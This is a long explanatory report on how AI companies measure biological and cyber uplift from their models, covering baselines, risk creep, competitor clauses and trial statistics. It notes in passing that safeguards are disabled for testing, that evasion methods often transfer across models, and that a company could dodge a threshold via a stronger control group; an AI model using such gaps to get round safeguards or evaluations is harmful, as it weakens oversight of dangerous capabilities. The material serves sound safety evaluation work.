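Google is clearer about using two baselines. It compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. When it decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a similarly capable model is already available with few safeguards. For the same reason, it may recommend weaker security against theft of a model's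 weights if comparable public models have weaker security.

At this second stage, Google also considers how often people have tried to misuse models of this kind and how severe the results were. Its safeguards must be stronger if attempts are likely and may be weaker otherwise. This uses background risk directly to set the strength of the response, but doesn't change the threshold. One drawback is that in biology, a short record of past attacks is weak evidence that a future attack is unlikely. OpenAI similarly considers other companies' deployments when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient.

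A fixed baseline would be much less useful without this second stage. Once one model has crossed a threshold based on the tools of 2021, every more capable successor will cross it too. In OpenAI's biology domain, a model reaches the level above High if it helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat or completes the whole process of making a biological threat by itself. Two models could therefore both be High even if 9 percent of novices succeed with one and 60 percent with the other. The threshold doesn't specify how much stronger the safeguards for the more capable model should be, so the company has to decide.

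### Risk creep

The main danger of a moving baseline is that total risk can grow through many steps that each look acceptable. Suppose that regulators allow any release that raises risk by no more than 10 percent compared with the world just before it. Ten models come out in turn, and each adds 5 percent to the risk left by the last. Every one of them passes, but the total after ten releases is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

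times the original, an increase of about 63 percent. After twenty releases, the risk would be more than two and a half times its original level.

With a fixed baseline and the same 10 percent limit, the second release would exceed the limit, because two successive increases of 5 percent compound to 10.25 percent. The second model's developer would have to add safeguards, even though its model caused the same percentage increase as the first.

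Releases come quickly enough for this to matter. Five companies that each released two models a year would complete the ten steps in a year. No company would have to deceive anyone or miscalculate, and each could correctly report that each of its models had added only about 5 percent.

In the two invented domains from earlier, with 1,000 and 10 expected deaths a year, ten successive increases of 5 percent would add about 629 deaths a year in the first and about 6 in the second.

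The example assumes that the increases accumulate, but they may not. If people who misuse AI switch from the ninth model to a tenth that is no more helpful to them, the tenth adds no risk. Defenders may also use the new models to bring the risk back down. A moving baseline would correctly register both effects for each release, but it would not track the total increase in risk across releases.

A stricter rule, that no release may add any risk, can prevent risk from creeping up even with a moving baseline. Some railway regulation follows this principle by requiring new systems to be at least as safe as the old ones. The rule would be very demanding for AI models, because a more capable model usually gives at least a little more help to someone.

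### The case for each kind of baseline

The argument for a moving baseline starts from what a company can change. In the example, withholding the tenth model would leave the risk at 1.55 times its original level instead of 1.63. That would prevent only about an eighth of the total increase, because the other nine models would still be in use. The company's customers would also lose any benefits the tenth model offered. If the model's dangerous abilities were already available elsewhere, withholding it would prevent almost no harm.

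Google states in its framework that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its recommended security levels are effective only if the entire field applies them. Even if a company protects its weights very carefully, the public gains little when anyone who would steal them can download an equivalent model for free.

Supporters of a fixed baseline can accept this arithmetic and still object to the conclusion. Each of the ten companies could make the same argument about its own release, and if all of them acted on it, risk would rise by 63 percent. Nearly all of that increase might be avoided if all ten kept to the original baseline. The small effect of one company's restraint is therefore a reason to adopt common rules rather than let each company use the others as an excuse.

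A fixed baseline also makes it easier to hold a company to its commitments. Outsiders can compare this year's model with last year's on the same scale, and the company can't make its model look safer by waiting for someone else to release a more dangerous one. With a moving baseline, "no meaningful uplift" might mean that a model is weak, or that the models it's compared with are already dangerous. Readers would need to know how risky the baseline is to tell which.

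Fixed baselines create practical problems that grow with time. Reconstructing what a person could have done with the tools of 2021 is harder now that search engines and everyday software contain AI. Some of the measured uplift may also come from changes that no AI company controls. A company could then spend heavily on safeguards against help that anyone can get elsewhere, and too little on dangers that only its model creates.

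Comparing a model with the present world shows how much its release changes risk, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to release it. A government deciding whether current rules are working needs to know how far risk has moved in total, which a comparison with a fixed point shows. However, companies use the comparison with the present world to justify weaker safeguards, which raises total risk.

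### When a competitor releases a dangerous model

The narrowest moving baseline is a single rival's model. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

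The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk level and press the US government for regulation. Google reaches much the same position through its release decisions, but it has no separate clause and no matching duty to announce that a rival's model influenced the outcome.

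OpenAI's condition on overall risk is the most important one, and it is harder to meet than it may appear. Total risk stays the same only if the people who would misuse the company's model could already get equally useful help from the rival. Equal test scores are not enough to show this, because the rival's model might be expensive, unavailable in some countries or hard for a novice to run. If a popular chatbot offers the same help to hundreds of millions of users, it may reach people who would never have looked for the rival's model. In the expected-harm formula, the number of attempts would rise even though the chance of success per attempt stayed the same.

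The justification also depends on the rival's model remaining available. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can repair the safeguards or withdraw the model at short notice. A company that relaxed its own safeguards in response to that model would then be the easiest source of dangerous help, and its original justification would no longer apply. OpenAI's clause does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if this happens.

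Keeping safeguards stronger than the rival's does not guarantee that total risk stays level either. Suppose that the rival's model gives in to 50 of every 100 harmful requests and OpenAI's to only one. OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until its model gives in to 40, which is still more protective. Someone whom one model refuses can try the other. If the two models fail independently, the chance that at least one of them helps rises from about 50 percent to

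1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70 percent

If every request that succeeds with OpenAI's model would also have succeeded with the rival's, the figure stays at 50 percent. The true figure is probably between the two, because methods of evading safeguards often work on several models but not all. To show that it had not raised the overall risk, OpenAI would have to measure how much the models' failures overlap, as well as which model fails more often.

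The requirement that a company remain more protective than its rival limits a race to the bottom. Two companies that both followed it could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The requirement offers less protection against a third developer that has no such rule. Every company with a competitor clause could then lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, and how much risk the industry accepted would depend on a company that had never agreed to a threshold.

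## How do uplift studies measure the difference a model makes?

Applying a threshold such as "meaningful help to novices" requires measuring the help. Researchers usually do this with an uplift study, an experiment that compares how people perform a task with an AI model and how others perform it without the model. Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to mean help with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means the change in performance from one version of a model to the next, measured without human participants.

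### The steps of a trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work similar to building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, was the largest public trial of hands-on biology. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

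Researchers first recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat model. Active Site wanted novices, so it recruited adults with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Of the 153 people who joined, 81 percent were undergraduates. Because researchers can't recruit real terrorists, Active Site had to assume that paid students are about as able and persistent. Their persistence is doubtful, since 25 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, whereas a determined attacker might keep trying for years.

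An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI models and 76 to a control group without them. If participants had chosen their own group, the most motivated might have picked the models and done better because of their motivation. Random assignment evens out such differences on average.

The baseline depends on what the control group is allowed to use. In Active Site's study, both groups could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked the control group from chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions, because answers from other people could have masked the models' effect.

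Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots before being randomly assigned to a group, but 40 percent of the group with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, draws on interviews with people who know these studies. The interviewees often saw participants use AI less than researchers expected, and sometimes rely on it too much. Most thought that testing a model's maximum capability requires participants who have had training or already know the tools.

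Active Site also switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. With the filters on, a participant might fail because the model refused to help, and researchers could mistake the refusal for the model's inability to help. Some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for such tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that even people with few resources can often get around the safeguards on a public model. A trial with safeguards on would instead measure how much the released product helps someone who does not evade them.

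Researchers can't legally or ethically test the dangerous task itself, so they substitute a safer one. Participants in Active Site's study measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a virus that laboratories use as a research tool, and measured RNA. The researchers told them the goals but not the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones.

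A substitute task can be easier than the real one in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. But an attacker could work more than four hours a day and ask a knowledgeable friend for help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends checking how closely a substitute task resembles the harmful one before generalising from one to the other.

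To score the results fairly, researchers define success in advance and keep the assessors from knowing who had AI. At Active Site, two couriers collected the samples, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them. After the trial ended, the team cut the amount of virus required for success by 80 percent because of practical constraints in the experiment. The team did not yet know which results belonged to which group, so it could not have chosen the new figure to favour either one.

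Researchers state the effect as a difference, a ratio or an amount of time saved. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group. That is a difference of 13.5 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.2, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The time saved may matter as much as the success rate for estimating harm, because an attacker who works faster can make more attempts.

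### Why rare success makes a trial weak

A trial can follow all these steps and still tell researchers little if hardly anyone succeeds. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of announcing an effect that does not exist. They also want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that does, which is known as the trial's statistical power. If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it, each group needs about

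n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

people. The number 7.85 follows from the two conventional error rates. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the gap that researchers hope to detect. A small gap therefore requires a very large trial, even when it represents a doubling.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People needed per group | People needed at a stricter standard |
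|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 | about 3,900 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 | about 730 |
| 30% | 60% | about 40 | about 67 |

The last column uses a 0.5 percent risk of a false alarm, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about cause and effect.

In a study with only 75 people in each group and success rates of 5 percent without the model and 10 percent with it, researchers would expect about four successes in the first group and seven or eight in the second. Chance typically shifts the gap between the groups by about three successes, nearly as much as the model's effect.

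Active Site's trial had this problem. Its planners assumed that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the group with models would complete the three core tasks. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90 percent power. But only 5 to 7 percent of each group completed the tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at such low rates means nearly doubling the success rate.

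Tasks can also be too easy. More than half of the control group succeeded at growing cells, so no model could have doubled the success rate on that task.

One remedy is to collect more information from each participant. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got, which revealed differences that did not show in the final pass rates. But progress through the early steps adds little danger if almost everyone still fails at a later step.

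*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes the development of a much smaller study, rejects statistical power as a goal. It argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Unlike a pass rate, such descriptions can explain why a model helps. However, companies use thresholds to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and a detailed description of how ten people worked cannot establish whether a model doubles anyone's chance of success.

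### Other ways to measure uplift

Computer-based tasks are cheaper than laboratory work, and each participant can attempt many of them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions with and without AI, and the platform logged all model use so that researchers could catch cheating in the control condition. On one long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the paper describing the key method. They acknowledge that this probably reduced the measurable uplift, because finding the paper is part of the work a model could have done.

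These studies can measure whether people reach correct answers but not whether they can put them into practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a survey of such experiments, which reports that the 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. The laboratory trial, however, found no significant increase in completed workflows. The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks, but a company that relied on only one result could reach the wrong conclusion about the other task.

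Researchers can also ask people to write a plan, which experts then grade. This method can cover parts of an attack that nobody could safely act out, and it shows whether a model fills gaps in a person's knowledge. It can't show whether the person could follow the plan. Graders may also give too much credit for polished writing, which AI produces easily. OpenAI's 2024 study with 50 experts and 50 students used broadly similar written tasks and found at most a mild improvement, which could have been due to chance.

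When nearly everyone can eventually finish a task, researchers can measure how long it takes. Every participant then contributes a completion time, so rare success is no longer a problem. But people with AI may do the work to a different standard or choose different work altogether. In May 2026, METR distinguished between uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they take on once they have AI, and uplift in the value of what they produce. These can differ widely. For example, a criminal who used to buy malicious software and now writes it with AI would not appear faster at an old task but might be much more dangerous.

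The quickest method is to compare models with one another, often without human participants. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, delivered preliminary findings on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra four days after receiving access on 26 October 2026, and finished its report before the model's release on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares the model's scores on biology tests with those of earlier models, and covers versions with and without safeguards. In cyber, AISI tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into its hardest network in every completed run with safeguards disabled, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

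If a new model scores consistently below one already judged safe, its developer has a good reason to skip a longer study, though any mistake about the old model carries over to the new one. The comparison is less useful for a model that scores higher, because the score does not indicate how much more a person could do with it. When a model works entirely by itself, however, a test without human participants measures the relevant ability directly.

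When researchers can't run an experiment, they ask experts for estimates. This is the only method that can cover an entire attack, including the attackers' motives and the number of victims. The biology trial was a rare chance to check such estimates. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the control group and 27 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, so the forecast for people with AI was about five times too high. There have been too few biological attacks to tell whether experts are better or worse at predicting real ones.

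### The loss of AI-free control groups

Experiments that compare people with and without AI need participants who will work without it, and such people are becoming harder to find. METR's experience with software developers shows how quickly this can happen. In its first study, from February to June 2025, experienced developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). METR began a second study that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

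By February 2026, METR (2026) considered the results of the second study unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

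The study probably underestimated the benefit of AI, because the missing people and tasks were those that developers expected AI to help most. Developers who had been in the first study now took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals ran from a substantial saving to a 9 percent slowdown.

People who agree to work without AI may still use it, sometimes without noticing, because search engines and office software include it. Suppose that 10 percent of people succeed at a task without AI and 20 percent with it. If 30 percent of the control group uses AI, its success rate rises to 13 percent, and the measured ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5. Researchers would then need about 440 people per group instead of about 200 to detect the difference.

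Active Site largely avoided this problem by supplying the computers and controlling the network, and only 4 of its 76 control participants reported using AI. But people who have learned to do research with chatbots may be worse at searching without them than similar people were in 2021. If so, even a trial that kept its control group from using chatbots would overstate uplift over the tools of 2021, the baseline in OpenAI's biology threshold.

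Researchers have proposed several replacements for the control group. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests estimating how long a task would have taken in 2022 and then timing a person who does it with the latest AI. The post puts the cost of testing each new model on 50 tasks at roughly $10,000. The weakness of this method is that any error in the estimate makes the result wrong by the same factor. If a task estimated at 80 hours would really have taken 40, the calculated speed-up is twice the true one.

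METR also surveyed 349 technical workers. The typical respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR has doubts about gains that large. Another METR project, which appears in its *Notes*, used 5,305 transcripts of its staff working with a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on the time saved.

Another design gives all participants AI but assigns them different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this approach. The researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model additional training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight,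 a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This design avoids both problems that spoiled the developer study. Participants don't have to give up AI, and because the task is fixed, they can't hold back the tasks for which AI would help most. But the 1.8 comes from a pilot on a single programming task, and it measures the gap between two models. A company could use it to judge whether its new model adds much to its old one, but not whether either model exceeds a threshold defined by a world without AI. In principle, researchers could multiply a series of such ratios back to the last model that anyone had compared with unaided people. Each ratio would add error, and the product would be meaningful only if the tasks and participants were similar throughout.

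### What a result can support

Luca Righetti, who was a senior author on the biology trial, drew five lessons from it in a piece published by METR. The most practical is that a trial of this size takes too long to run before each model release. Four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from releases, and using their results to check the quick tests that companies run on every model.

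That schedule suits only releases that a company can reverse if a trial finds unexpected uplift, so it doesn't work for models with downloadable weights. Righetti also advises companies to think in advance about which results would require safeguards, and to build those safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good filters take months to develop.

METR identifies a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation, as the main constraint on uplift trials. Money is a smaller obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, and including another model would have cost little more. The next trials will also be harder to design. Active Site tested whether novices could carry out established procedures, but some of the worst scenarios involve teams of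 experts creating something new. Such teams are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define when nobody has done the task before.

Righetti's remaining lesson is that nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate how much models help in the real world. Participants may not have learned to use the models well, and outsiders may later build tools that make the same models more useful. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, an essay published with CSET, argues more generally that an evaluation is an experiment and supports only claims about what it measured under the conditions of the test. A person who can pick the capital of Laos from four options may be unable to name it unprompted. Similarly, a model that finds errors that testers inserted into published laboratory instructions may be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed.

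By this standard, the Active Site trial supports only the claim that access to the models of mid-2025 did not produce a very large increase in the number of novices who completed the core tasks in eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. It does not establish that the models were useless, and it supports no direct conclusion about experts or later models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Better models could remove the obstacle of wrong advice without any change in the participants.

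Batalis does not regard these limits as a reason to distrust evaluations, because a well-run experiment can be informative without answering every question. But a company has to decide whether to release a model even when no experiment matches that decision exactly, so it will have to make inferences that go beyond its tests. It should state these inferences separately from the results so that others can challenge them.

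### From uplift to harm

The inference from uplift to harm is the largest of these. In the expected-harm formula, a trial provides evidence about P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and usually tests only some of the stages that P depends on. To estimate risk, the Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift with the number of people who might attack, how likely they are to try, and how often they would succeed in real conditions, but it says there is no agreed method for doing this.

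A trial cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack, because its participants try the task only when researchers ask and pay them to. If a model's main effect were to persuade people that they could carry out an attack, the groups with and without the model might perform equally well in the laboratory while attempts outside it multiplied. A trial also cannot measure how severe an attack would be, because researchers deliberately choose substitute tasks in which success harms nobody. Estimates of both have to come from crime statistics, past attacks, intelligence or expert judgement.

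## What does the evidence show in biology, where attacks are almost unknown?

Estimates of the background risk in biology come almost entirely from expert judgement, because there have been too few sophisticated attacks to calculate a rate. Researchers ask well-informed people for probabilities and combine their answers.

### Estimates of the background risk

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records, how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent.

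The institute then asked how that chance would change if AI had certain abilities. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about experiments that have gone wrong. If each epidemic killed 100,000 people, the smallest number that counted, the increase would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

Most respondents did not expect AI to do so well on the test until after 2030, but the institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a fivefold increase in the estimated risk. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median in a later survey by the same institute was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is loose because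 the second panel had different members and its question also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, it suggests that people attach more risk to a test result when it is hypothetical than when it has happened.

Estimates also varied widely around the median. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the annual risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. This 200-fold range in estimates of the background risk is far larger than any uplift researchers have measured in biology.

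It is also unclear whose estimates to prefer. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which 6.6 percent of novices completed the core tasks without AI and 5.2 percent completed them with it. The median virologist predicted 30 and 40 percent, while the generalist forecasters came much closer with 8 and 16 percent. The groups were small, and predicting a trial is a different skill from predicting an epidemic, but the virologists' performance gives little reason to trust their figures over anyone else's. The fifteen people who predicted the trial best gave a median background risk of 0.18 percent.

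Another approach is to divide an attack into parts and look for evidence about each. Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for attacks by individuals or very small groups. It estimates how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try each year, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. Some of these numbers have a factual basis, such as the roughly 20 million people with science degrees. Others are extrapolated from case studies and comparable events in other fields. For example, Righetti assumes that about three in every 100 million capable science graduates would try each year.

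The result is an annual risk of 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the report gave a median estimate of 0.1 percent. They made their estimates while reviewing Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. The 0.15 percent figure is also not directly comparable to the survey's 0.3 percent, since the second survey, at least, explicitly included laboratory accidents.

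### What the laboratory trial found

Active Site's eight-week trial is still the best evidence on how much AI models affect novices' ability to do hands-on lab work. The trial mainly measured how many of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

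Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.759 for this comparison, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76 percent of the time. The trial therefore offers no evidence that the models helped people finish the whole sequence, but too few people succeeded to rule out that they did.

The table gives the results for each task. The completion rates come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the ratios come from the full paper.

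| Task | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
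| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest gain was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 percent of those without, a gap less likely to be due to chance (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because leaving out people who stopped coming partly undoes the random assignment, and a trial with this many comparisons can easily produce one such result by luck.

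Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after the trial. With it, they estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the benefit was probably modest and that an effect above 2.6 times is unlikely. But the interval includes 2, so the largest trial of its kind does not establish whether the models of mid-2025 would have crossed a company's threshold set at a doubling.

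Records of the participants' progress are slightly more favourable to the models. People with AI were more likely to start the tasks, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The exception was the last step of assembling DNA.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it was helping less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavier users of the models did not do detectably better at growing cells than lighter users, so simply using the models more does not seem to have been enough to improve results.

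The trial was simpler than a real project in other ways besides providing a laboratory. Participants did not have to obtain materials, and they did each task separately, without using the product of one in the next. A model might help more or less with those parts of a project than it did with the tasks in the trial.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis that weakens the common interpretation that the result confirmed tacit knowledge as the real barrier to making a virus. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work and find hard to put into words. The researchers went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the people with AI and looked at a part of the DNA task that required no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a list and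 a suitable method for joining them, which they could do at a computer.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials and 12 finished the task. The original scoring counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right choice, but many of them had requested several alternatives, with the right pieces among them. This made it look as if nearly everyone had known what to do and most had failed in the lab. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 41 percent, about twice the 21 percent implied by the original scoring.

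These figures allow a rough estimate of what better advice might have achieved. If a model had steered all 60 people to a workable plan and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished the task. That is 32 percent, compared with 18 percent of the group without AI, and the ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. The estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or able than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway.

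According to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly written questions, which novices often ask, much better. Only a new trial could show how much more novices would achieve with the improved advice. Before the reanalysis came out, Parry and colleagues' panel expected little change. The median forecast was that 7 percent of people with AI would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low if bad advice was as large an obstacle as the notebooks suggest.

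### Why the studies disagree

Novices gain far more from AI when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts who used only the internet on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. The models' ordinary safeguards hindered participants little, since 89.6 percent reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

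The gap exists partly because a person can hand over most of the work in a computer-based task. A novice can copy a correct answer without understanding it. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some people must have ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. In a laboratory, a person still has to carry out the advice, and some of it is easier to follow from a video than from text.

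Novices also can't easily tell when a model is wrong, which Hong and colleagues suggest is one reason good test scores did not carry over to their trial. A novice may spend a week acting on a bad suggestion, while an expert could discard it and ask a better question. One error then spoils everything that depends on it, whereas a wrong answer on a written test usually loses only the marks for that question.

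For accuracy to rise by a factor of 4.16, people without AI must have been right less than a quarter of the time, which left much more room for improvement than Active Site's cell-growing task did. The gap between 4.16 and 1.42 is therefore partly due to the choice of tasks, and neither number measures how much AI helps in biology as a whole.

Two smaller laboratory studies are inconclusive. The Los Alamos trial had ten participants and found signs of a benefit from AI that could easily have been due to chance. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no benefit. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that everyone in the pilot did surprisingly well, including those without AI, which led the company to suspect that tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than many believe. However, the pilot's procedures were basic, and most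 of Active Site's participants later failed at harder ones.

Older studies asked people to write plans. In RAND (2024), teams of researchers posed as terrorists and planned a biological attack. All the teams had the internet, and some were randomly assigned a language model as well. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. This study and OpenAI's from the same year tested models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly useful for showing how recently the effect was too small to detect.

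### Anthropic's multiples

Anthropic has also relied on written plans, and has turned the results into a ratio it can compare with a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists only Anthropic as having run a trial of this type. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the required steps. Anthropic reports that people with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

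In a second kind of trial, people with doctorates in biology write a protocol, or detailed instructions, for reconstructing a virus. The multiple is the average score of those with the model divided by the average score of those without it. Anthropic's first figure was 1.82, and its trial for Claude Opus 4.5 gave 1.97. The company's signal for concern was 2.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to mean anything by itself. If the groups were about as small as those in the planning trial, one unusually good or bad protocol could have moved the result across the threshold. A company could also avoid the signal without falsifying anything by recruiting a slightly stronger control group.

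The April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview show how much the multiple depends on the control group. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for that model, average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 with the model working as an agent, where 1 is a perfect protocol. That is a multiple of about 2.5. If the control group had known a little more and scored 0.37, the multiple would have been 1.8, below the signal, even though the model would have been just as dangerous.

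A ratio of scores also has no fixed relationship to the chance that a protocol would work. Graders award points for each correct part, but a single fatal mistake makes the whole protocol fail. Doubling the average score from 0.3 to 0.6 could therefore leave the share of working protocols at zero. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 multiplies it by only about 1.2, but might remove the last fatal mistake from many protocols.

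Counts of critical failures are more informative. In the Mythos Preview trial, protocols written with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. If these failures were scattered at random and a single one was enough to ruin a protocol, about 0.14 percent of the Opus protocols would be sound, compared with about 1.4 percent of the Mythos protocols. Sound protocols would be ten times as common, even though the average number of failures fell by only about a third. Real failures probably cluster, since a confused participant makes several, so the true factor could be quite different, and it can't be calculated from either the score or the average number of failures.

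A sound written protocol does not guarantee a successful attack, and Anthropic describes its text-based trials as imperfect proxies for real attacks. The multiple covers only part of the chance of success, so with a multiple of 2, the annual risk could stay the same or much more than double.

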